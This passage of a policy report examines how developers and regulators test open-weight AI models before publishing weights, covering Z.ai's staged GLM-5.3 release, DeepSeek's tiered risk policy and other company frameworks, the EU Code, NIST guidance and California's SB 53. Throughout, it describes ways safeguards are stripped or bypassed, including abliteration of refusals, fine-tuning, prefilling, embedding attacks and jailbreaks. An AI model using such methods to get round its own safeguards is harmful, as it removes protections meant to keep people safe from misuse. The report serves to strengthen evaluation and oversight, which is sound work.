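| Capability of the modified model, with the margin added | Could defenders remove most of the added danger in time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below the fixed limit and no higher than the best downloadable model | Not needed | Release |
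| Below the fixed limit but higher than the best downloadable model | Yes | Staged release, lasting as long as the repairs take |
| Below the fixed limit but higher than the best downloadable model | No | Withhold the weights and offer hosted access |
| Above the fixed limit | Either | Withhold the weights |

The last row applies even if an equally dangerous model is already public. Withholding the new model may prevent little harm in the short run, but if developers could exceed the limit whenever someone else had, the least careful developer would set it for everyone. The new model may also be cheaper or easier to run than the first.

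For GLM-5.3, the procedure points to a staged release. A modified copy complied in every simulated run, and the model could build complete exploits where the previous leading open-weight model had built none. The danger lay mostly in software flaws, which defenders can fix. Much of this evidence came after the release, but Z.ai knew in August that the model's exploit score had more than doubled.

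### What Z.ai's two-week delay achieved

Z.ai chose a staged release for GLM-5.3. In the two weeks before it published the weights, it gave early access to selected security partners, carried out safety assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons. The delay is an important precedent because it showed that a company competing on openness could postpone a release and say why.

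The practical effect was probably small. Two weeks is enough to warn the owners of the most important software, but hardly enough to fix 1,097 serious or moderately serious flaws across hundreds of projects and get the fixes to users. The defenders with access to Mythos Preview had almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A delay in August also could not have prevented the attacks in Epoch's experiment, because the Firefox versions involved had not yet come out.

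Z.ai's work on safeguards had little lasting effect, given how easily Anthropic got past them afterwards. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. A company can enforce such a rule on its own servers, but once the weights are public, the rule works only if the company has removed those functions from the published version. Tests of the released model found no sign that Z.ai had done so. In Irregular's tests, which used the official weights, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

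Independent results came too late to affect the decision. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights were released, and Anthropic followed 12 days after that. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If those teams had received a hosted version without filters in August, and Z.ai had waited for their findings, the delay would have been about a month or two instead of two weeks.

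Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still on hold. Flash has 320 billion parameters and the main model has 753 billion, so Flash may be considerably less dangerous. But a developer who delays a model because of a particular skill should test any smaller versions for that skill before releasing their weights.

The delay's greatest weakness was that Z.ai announced its approximate length before the assessments were finished. A stage can influence the decision only if some result would extend it or stop the release. The developer should state in advance which tests the modified model must pass, who will run them and what happens if it fails. For a model like GLM-5.3, the developer could also require that the owners of the most widely used affected software ship their fixes before the release.

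## What company frameworks require at each level

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company tests for, which results it would consider too dangerous, and how it would respond. For an open-weight model, it matters a great deal which version the framework requires staff to test, because a company can follow its framework fully without ever testing a copy with its refusals removed.

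A test at a given access level is "required" if the framework mandates it, "implied" if it follows from one of the framework's stated aims, and "absent" otherwise. These labels describe only the frameworks, and some companies have run tests that their frameworks do not mention.

### DeepSeek's rules for hosting and for weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The most detailed account of it is 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which is based on copies that readers had saved and gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may only be correcting it, so it is unclear whether the rules are in force.

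The policy requires separate risk assessments for the hosted service and the downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews reports that each also needs its own approval, so permission to host a model does not include permission to publish its weights.

DeepSeek assesses four areas of risk:

- Cyberattacks, mainly a model's ability to carry them out on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological weapons, including whether a model makes any stage easier, from design to use.
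- Harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large numbers of people or sways powerful decision-makers.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists, in order, three questions that testers must answer in each area: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that has both the ability and the tendency.

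An attacker who downloads the weights gets all of the model's capabilities, can change its inclinations within hours by fine-tuning it, and is no longer subject to the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers. A finding that the model could help with an attack but tends not to is therefore much less useful for assessing the released weights than for assessing the hosted service.

#### How the tiers work

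DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers, L1 to L3, by comparing it with other companies' models. If c is the model's capability in one risk area, o is that of the strongest open-weight model and f is that of the leading closed models, then:

L1: c < o

L2: o ≤ c < f

L3: c ≥ f

| Tier | What DeepSeek must do before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
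| L2 | Analyse how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, apply safeguards strictly, test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Show through the red-line analysis that a documented safety margin remains, and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it will not accept, from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines across the four areas, each defined by where someone uses the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do.

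Each area gets its own tier, and a model's overall ranking does not count. If a model were L1 in biology and L2 in cyber, DeepSeek would have to meet the L2 conditions before publishing it. Separate tiers make sense for models like GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability grew much faster than its developer had planned.

The red lines can stop small increases in risk from adding up over several releases, if DeepSeek keeps them fixed. DeepSeek also has to record how much a release adds to existing risk, how much it contributes to cumulative risk, and the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm.

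If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. Its options include pausing, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

#### Who decides

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases.

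That independence is valuable, but the final decision stays with people whose employer benefits from a popular release. The policy sets no numerical limits for the L3 margin, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the analysis behind it, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the margin is generous or very thin.

Outsiders should still learn more than they do now. The documentation for each new model must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated it under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and give the reasons for release. If DeepSeek follows this rule, readers will at least see which version of the model it tested.

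### What "without guardrails" leaves out

For open-weight models, the most important test in DeepSeek's policy is the guardrail-free evaluation, in which testers switch off the protections on DeepSeek's servers. 程 lists it as a condition for L2. 刘, 赵 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as applying to every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish. The broader reading is more likely, and the L2 condition may repeat the general rule.

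This test covers text-only access to the bare weights. The model still has all its refusal training, which an attacker can remove. No published account, including 程's part-by-part review of the document, mentions a test with refusals removed or after fine-tuning, so the policy probably requires neither.

The omission is probably not due to ignorance. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, warned that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections.

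One L2 condition comes closer to addressing the problem by requiring DeepSeek to prioritize safeguards that still work after release. To find out which ones do, testers would have to attack them as someone with the weights would, so the condition implies testing modified models. But it is a weaker requirement than one that specifies a test and an attack budget.

The accounts also don't specify whether the guardrail-free test must include jailbreaks. A test that used only direct requests would have given a perfect score to the version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that FAR.AI jailbroke every time.

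#### Refusals can change the tier

Leaving refusals in place can put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose DeepSeek measures how many hacking tasks a new model completes, and the model refuses some of them. All the figures are invented:

| | Filters off, refusals intact | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's new model | 28% | 42% |
| Strongest existing open-weight model | 30% | 36% |
| Tier of the new model | L1 | L2 |

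With its refusals intact, the new model appears weaker than what the public already has, so DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary assessment. But anyone who used abliteration to remove the refusals from both models would find the new one stronger. If DeepSeek had removed the refusals before its assessment, the release would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

The comparison with closed models has the opposite bias, which makes the policy stricter. DeepSeek can test a rival's closed model only through the rival's API, where filters and refusals may lower the score. A lower score for the rival makes L3 easier to reach.

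Chance also matters near a boundary. On a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 52% will score below one with a true rate of 48% about a quarter of the time, if the two scores vary independently. A cautious developer would treat a near tie as L2.

#### Where GLM-5.3 would have fallen

For example, GLM-5.3 would have been L2 in cyber under these tiers, because it was well ahead of earlier open-weight models at writing exploits but CAISI placed it behind the leading American systems.

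A model that could build complete exploits would thus have been in the middle tier, where DeepSeek only has to consider a staged release. L3 would apply only if an open-weight developer matched the most capable closed models in some area, which AISI's estimates suggest is still uncommon in cyber. For most flagship releases, the L2 red-line analysis will matter far more than the documented margin at L3.

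### OpenAI, Meta and Google

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes further than DeepSeek's policy in specifying which version of the model to test. It calls for capability tests on a model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which testers may have to make separately. The rule also applies to closed models, but it covers much of what an attacker gains from a short fine-tuning run or abliteration. The framework also lists publishing the weights among the changes that can require a new assessment.

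The framework doesn't specify how testers should remove the refusals, or explicitly require them to train the model in dangerous skills. But it is meant to estimate what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model, and an attacker with open weights can fine-tune, so the framework implies skill training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on gpt-oss went beyond the explicit requirements.

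A model that reached High capability would be hard to release with open weights under this framework. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys such a model. Its examples include monitoring how people use the model and limiting access to trusted users, which a company can do only on its own servers. The same version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High-capability system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

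Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, of February 2025, starts with catastrophic scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta then assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out. It will not release a model that gives significant help towards one of these scenarios, and will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one.

Meta's framework requires testers to consider how the company intends to release the model and to equip the model with the tools that a particular attacker might use to make it more capable. For an open-weight release, this implies testing without filters and after fine-tuning, but the framework lets Meta choose the methods and the budget. A tester could reasonably satisfy it by adding software, without retraining the weights.

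Meta's framework also ties the test to the tools available at the time, and the one-command abliteration tool appeared only nine months after Meta published the framework.

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes experiments in which volunteers attempted hacking and weapons-planning tasks with and without the model. Such experiments measure real assistance better than a multiple-choice test does, but a version that still refuses some requests would help volunteers less than a copy modified to remove those refusals.

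The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Its tests are meant to give early warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Under the framework, testers should equip the model with supporting software and other enhancements to approximate what other people will build with it. Fine-tuning could count as an enhancement, but the framework has no separate tests for open-weight models.

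Google's framework warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards and reach the critical capabilities. By that reasoning, Google could not rely on refusal training to make the weights of a model at a critical level safe to publish.

Google's open Gemma models have been much smaller than its flagship Gemini models and probably well below those levels. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, was better at science than earlier Gemma models, so Google ran extra tests on whether someone could misuse it to create harmful substances. Google concluded that the risk was low. The announcement did not describe a version trained to help create such substances, so readers cannot tell how much that training would have changed the result.

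### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Companies that never plan to publish weights therefore have a reason to run the same tests.

Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required testers to assume that "jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" and to test models without their safety training. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from further fine-tuning. Anthropic publishes no weights, but its written standard for modified weights was stricter than the one in DeepSeek's policy, which was designed for open release.

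The policy also set a level of protection against theft, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It aimed to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most other attackers, but not the most capable state-backed hackers or sophisticated insiders. The attackers most likely to steal a model are therefore among those best able to retrain it. For a closed model, skill training deserves more weight in testing than abliteration, which takes few resources.

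According to 程, DeepSeek's policy is also to protect its models and infrastructure against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of parameters. This is most important for a model that fails the L3 test, because DeepSeek could still host it, and withholding the weights would protect the public only as long as nobody stole them.

If there is a 10% chance that someone steals and publishes the weights before better models make them obsolete, withholding them prevents about 90% of the expected harm of a public release. The remaining 10% depends on how well the weights are secured, and filters on the hosted service cannot reduce it.

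A theft still differs from a release. A thief may keep the weights secret, so fewer people would use them. The developer may also not know about the theft for months, so defenders would get no warning. After a public release, they at least know which model to prepare for.

### The frameworks compared

The table covers the frameworks that describe their tests in enough detail to compare. Companies revise these documents often, so the ratings apply only to the versions dated here. Choosing between "implied" and "absent" sometimes required judgement.

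| Framework | Text-only, without hosted safeguards | Prefilling, embedding or activation | Fine-tuning or editing to remove refusals | Fine-tuning to add skill | Deciding words or passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Required | Absent | Implied from L2 | Absent | Tests "without guardrails"; priority for safeguards that last after release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Implied | Absent | Required | Implied | "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" |
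| Meta, February 2025 | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied | Tests must reflect the planned release and attackers' tools |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied | Tests should include supporting software and other enhancements |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (for stolen weights) | Implied | Absent | Required | Implied | "jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" |

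None of the five frameworks mentions prefilling, embedding attacks or activation attacks. This omission matters less for a model protected by refusal training, because testing the capabilities of a version that rarely refuses already shows what the model can do when it complies.

The gap matters more if a developer relies on unlearning or on safeguards against fine-tuning, because embedding attacks and abliteration have defeated such protections. A developer could remove the model's refusals, see a low score and conclude that the knowledge was gone, even though another method would have recovered it.

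None of the frameworks specifies a budget for fine-tuning, so two companies could both report that they had tested a fine-tuned model even if one had put far more effort into the fine-tuning.

### Companies whose practice runs ahead of their rules

ChinaTechNews reports that people have described DeepSeek's policy as the first Chinese company policy designed specifically for open-weight releases. DeepSeek's Chinese rivals have so far announced measures for particular models. These measures can be more demanding than a framework, but a company can drop them with the next model without breaking a written rule.

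When Tencent introduced Hy4 on November 4, 2026, it said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), which retells the Reuters report, adds that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into other people's systems and probing them for weaknesses, and that it trained the model to find flaws in software and help repair them.

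Tencent's own security staff then tested Hy4 and found no sign that it increased the risk of hacking. They also concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. The company said it would publish the weights later, along with a report on the safety tests. The delay gives outsiders time to examine the hosted model, and Tencent could still decide not to release the weights.

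Filtering training data is less certain to work for hacking than for biology. A model that can find flaws in order to repair them can also do part of an attacker's work, and anyone can find attack code online to use for fine-tuning. The most informative result in Tencent's report would be Hy4's hacking score after fine-tuning on the material that was filtered out.

Moonshot made a similar change to Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *South China Morning Post* report. The summary states that Tencent removed Hy4's ability to hack, which is a stronger claim than saying it limited the model's training data.

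FAR.AI's prefilling test of Kimi K3.1 Pro neither confirms nor refutes the report about Moonshot, because the test measured compliance, not hacking skill. To check Moonshot's measure, a tester would have to compare the model's performance on hacking tasks before and after fine-tuning.

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has also announced that it will reduce its advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网. Such an announcement states a goal but doesn't commit the company to testing whether the reduction lasts after the models are modified.

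Z.ai and the French company Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to assess severe risks before deployment, set limits on them and publish a framework. The commitments let each company choose its tests and did not require testing fine-tuned or abliterated weights, so a company could comply without learning how its model behaved once its refusals were removed. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 went beyond what the commitments explicitly required.

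The Concordia AI assessment that DeepSeek commissioned included adaptive jailbreaks, which are a harder test than switching off the filters and more than DeepSeek's policy seems to require. But the policy calls for an evaluation before release, and the results came out months after the weights. OpenAI finished its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss before release. Thinking Machines also tested Inkling with refusals removed, but it has not yet published the detailed framework it promised.

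## What public rules and guidance require

A company can drop a test from its safety framework by publishing a new version. Laws are harder to avoid, but the few that cover advanced AI models mostly let the developer choose the tests. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are binding. The US government's guidance on misuse and its arrangement for testing models before release are both voluntary. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by a consultancy and a research laboratory, not a government.

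### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

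Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that even the Code's ordinary documentation duties exempt free, open-source models only if they pose no such risk. The overview gives August 2, 2027 as the deadline for companies to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. For newer models, the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A model released in autumn 2026 is therefore already subject to enforcement, while one from early 2025 has about eight months left to comply.

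The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Many open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of operations. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters used per token × training tokens), a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the threshold.

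The legal definition concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so computing power is not the only criterion. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they want the Commission to limit enforcement to risks specific to the frontier. A very narrow reading could exclude the best open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by several months.

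#### How hard evaluators must try

The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out what the model can do. It suggests methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing while the model runs, and added software and tools. It does not list access levels that every developer must test.

People who download a model can attack it with any level of access, so the Code implies that companies should test an open-weight model at every level. The Code also requires safeguards robust enough for the way the company plans to release the model, and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples of what they should withstand. A filter on the company's servers cannot meet that requirement for downloaded weights.

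The company must report these results to the AI Office. The report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is "fully elicited", which is close to reporting the gap between access levels.

Under the Code, companies should expect thieves comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but the Code sets no budget for misuse tests. A similar description of the people who might fine-tune released weights would make it easier to compare companies' tests.

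#### What outside evaluators get

Companies that sign the Code must test the model themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. Outside testing is not required if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already met the Code's conditions, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

The European Commission's text calls for these evaluators to have adequate access, including, as appropriate, access to activations, gradients, raw output scores and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators with that access could go well beyond text prompts. However, "access to model activations" might mean only reading them, and abliteration requires changing them. A company could also cite the words "as appropriate" to argue that a particular test needs less access.

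Evaluators must also have enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which is only 10 business days.

After release, the company must keep giving some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights meets part of this duty, but a company with an internal version without refusals would still have to offer that version to the evaluators, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe.

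#### Remedies that come too late for weights

If the risks are unacceptable, a company that has signed the Code must not release the model, or must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. For an open-weight model, only withholding release is fully effective. The Code reflects this difference in one place, where it lists initially withholding the weights as an example of a safeguard.

It also requires a safety margin to account for weak testing and for people disabling or bypassing the safeguards. That margin has to be large for published weights, because the company cannot repair the safeguards in copies that other people hold.

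The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It must submit its full report by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company sends an interim report. Officials might first see the detailed test results three weeks after the weights became public. If the model were hosted instead, they could still press the company to withdraw it.

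The Code also exempts a company from its rules on weight theft for any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. For any other model, the company must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the clearest official description of testing by access level in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. The agency recommends that red teams, who act as attackers, consider each level of access, from limited API use to direct access to a model's code and parameters. They should then find the lowest level at which they can achieve their goal.

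Suppose a red team cannot get a model to help with a cyberattack through text or prefilling, but succeeds after abliteration. Abliteration requires access to the weights, which a download provides and an ordinary API does not. The same results could therefore support hosting the model and be evidence against publishing its weights.

The lowest access level at which an attack succeeds shows where the safeguards fail, but not how much more dangerous someone could make the model with deeper access. NIST partly addresses this gap by also recommending that evaluators get the best performance they can from the model, including by fine-tuning it, and account for attackers who could spend more than they did. If a red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate with extra access or easier tasks. For example, it could give the team a copy of the model with its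 refusals already removed.

The guidance also suggests leaving a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after the release, and a larger one for more severe or uncertain risks. It recommends considering an API release before publishing weights.

NIST's guide on the misuse risks of dual-use AI models is not binding. The latest version appears to be the second public draft, from January 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) reported on the first draft, and a March 2026 update to that article still described the guide as a voluntary draft.

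### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose. But they must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with extremely large amounts of computing.

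SB 53 requires no test at any access level, but it can make a company's promises enforceable. If a large developer's framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, and the developer tests only the ordinary version, it risks a penalty. Another developer could legally test only the ordinary version if it had promised no more than that in its framework.

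*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of company policies against 65 criteria, observes that legislation increasingly draws on these policies. As the policies gain legal weight, a specific promise could do more harm to the company that makes it, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

Publication still helps outsiders see which version of a model a company intends to test. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows companies to redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They generally have to describe and justify each redaction, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

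The law's reach is also limited. Its legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Many open-weight models fit one of those descriptions.

### US government access before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

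It is not publicly known whether testers receive the weights or only a hosted model. As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

If government testers get only a hosted model, they cannot abliterate or fine-tune it unless the company provides tools for that. Thirty days, or about 20 business days, would be enough for many tests if the government had suitable access from the first day.

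The government also has powers outside the voluntary framework. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. A similar order could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

### A private framework from China

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is not a government rule, so it affects a release only if a company chooses to follow it, as DeepSeek did.

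The framework defines its red lines in three parts, following the method of version 1.0, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes. Publishing a model's weights changes two of these parts, the setting and the source of the threat, even if the model stays the same, so a developer cannot simply reuse an analysis of the hosted service.

This implies more tests, but DeepSeek's policy adopts the red lines without clearly committing the company to test modified weights. DeepSeek has also been a paying client of Concordia AI, which is a good reason for other evaluators to check whether DeepSeek meets the standard.

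TC260, a national standards committee, wrote China's official guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The framework isn't mandatory, but in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

### A developer who tested only text

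A hypothetical developer is large enough for all these rules to apply and already offers a hosted model in Europe and California. Its testers sent the model 300 harmful requests using the best public jailbreaks, and the model fulfilled three. All the testing used text-only access. The company now wants to publish the model's weights.

If the company has signed the EU Code, it cannot properly publish the model on this evidence. Its testers have not matched what attackers could do by changing the model, and they do not know whether the model's safeguards withstand fine-tuning. The company would have to run more tests and find the risks acceptable before publishing.

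The Code does not explicitly say that publishing weights requires a new assessment. But it requires one when a model's use or "affordances" will change materially, and it lists release strategies among the sources of risk. A developer's lawyers might argue that no new assessment is needed because the model is already on the market and its weights have not changed. That argument is weak because signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

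The company also probably can't use the exception for "similarly safe" models by arguing that the downloadable model would get the same benchmark scores as the hosted one. The exception does not apply if a known difference in safeguards could materially increase the risk, and the downloadable model lacks the hosted one's filters.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Would it stop the release? | Would it demand more tests? |
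|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Yes, until the company has tested for attackers with the weights and found the risk acceptable | Yes |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | None | No, but it advises considering a delay if the company cannot manage the risk | It recommends them, up to direct access to the parameters |
| SB 53 | Binding | Only if the company's own framework rules out the release | Only if the company's own framework promises them |
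| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | None | Only if the company has adopted the red lines and the model crosses one | Implied, because more people could modify the model |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary | Not by itself | Not public |

Of the five, only the EU Code would clearly delay the release. Even then, the company would make the decision itself, and the AI Office might not see the full evidence until the weights were public.

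### Whether rules should prescribe access levels

Casper and colleagues found that developers have published few tests of modified weights when testing is voluntary. A legal requirement would make results easier to compare and would keep careful companies from losing time to rivals that skip the tests.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would go much further. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would check that companies complied. For an open-weight model, those levels would make sense only if examiners applied them to a modified copy, since attackers could use one.

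The argument for letting evaluators choose their methods is that attacks change faster than rules. The one-command abliteration tool, for example, appeared four months after the Commission published its Code. With a fixed list of attacks, developers would also know what to prepare for. If a rule had prescribed the weak attack that Hossain and colleagues tried on the safeguard Booster, a model with Booster could have passed despite failing against the full-strength attack.

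That is a good objection to prescribing particular attacks, but a much weaker one to prescribing access levels, because access levels follow from how language models work and change far less often. A rule could require a result for every access level that a release makes available and let evaluators choose the attacks.

Some evaluators would then choose weak attacks, deliberately or not. Regulators could require evaluators to report their budget and number of attempts, and to show that the same attacks work on a similar model known to be vulnerable. To limit the cost, a rule could let developers skip testing whether fine-tuning gives the model dangerous skills if a version with refusals removed performs far below a fixed limit.

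Such a rule would also need a deadline, so that regulators and outside evaluators receive the results early enough to object before the weights are public.
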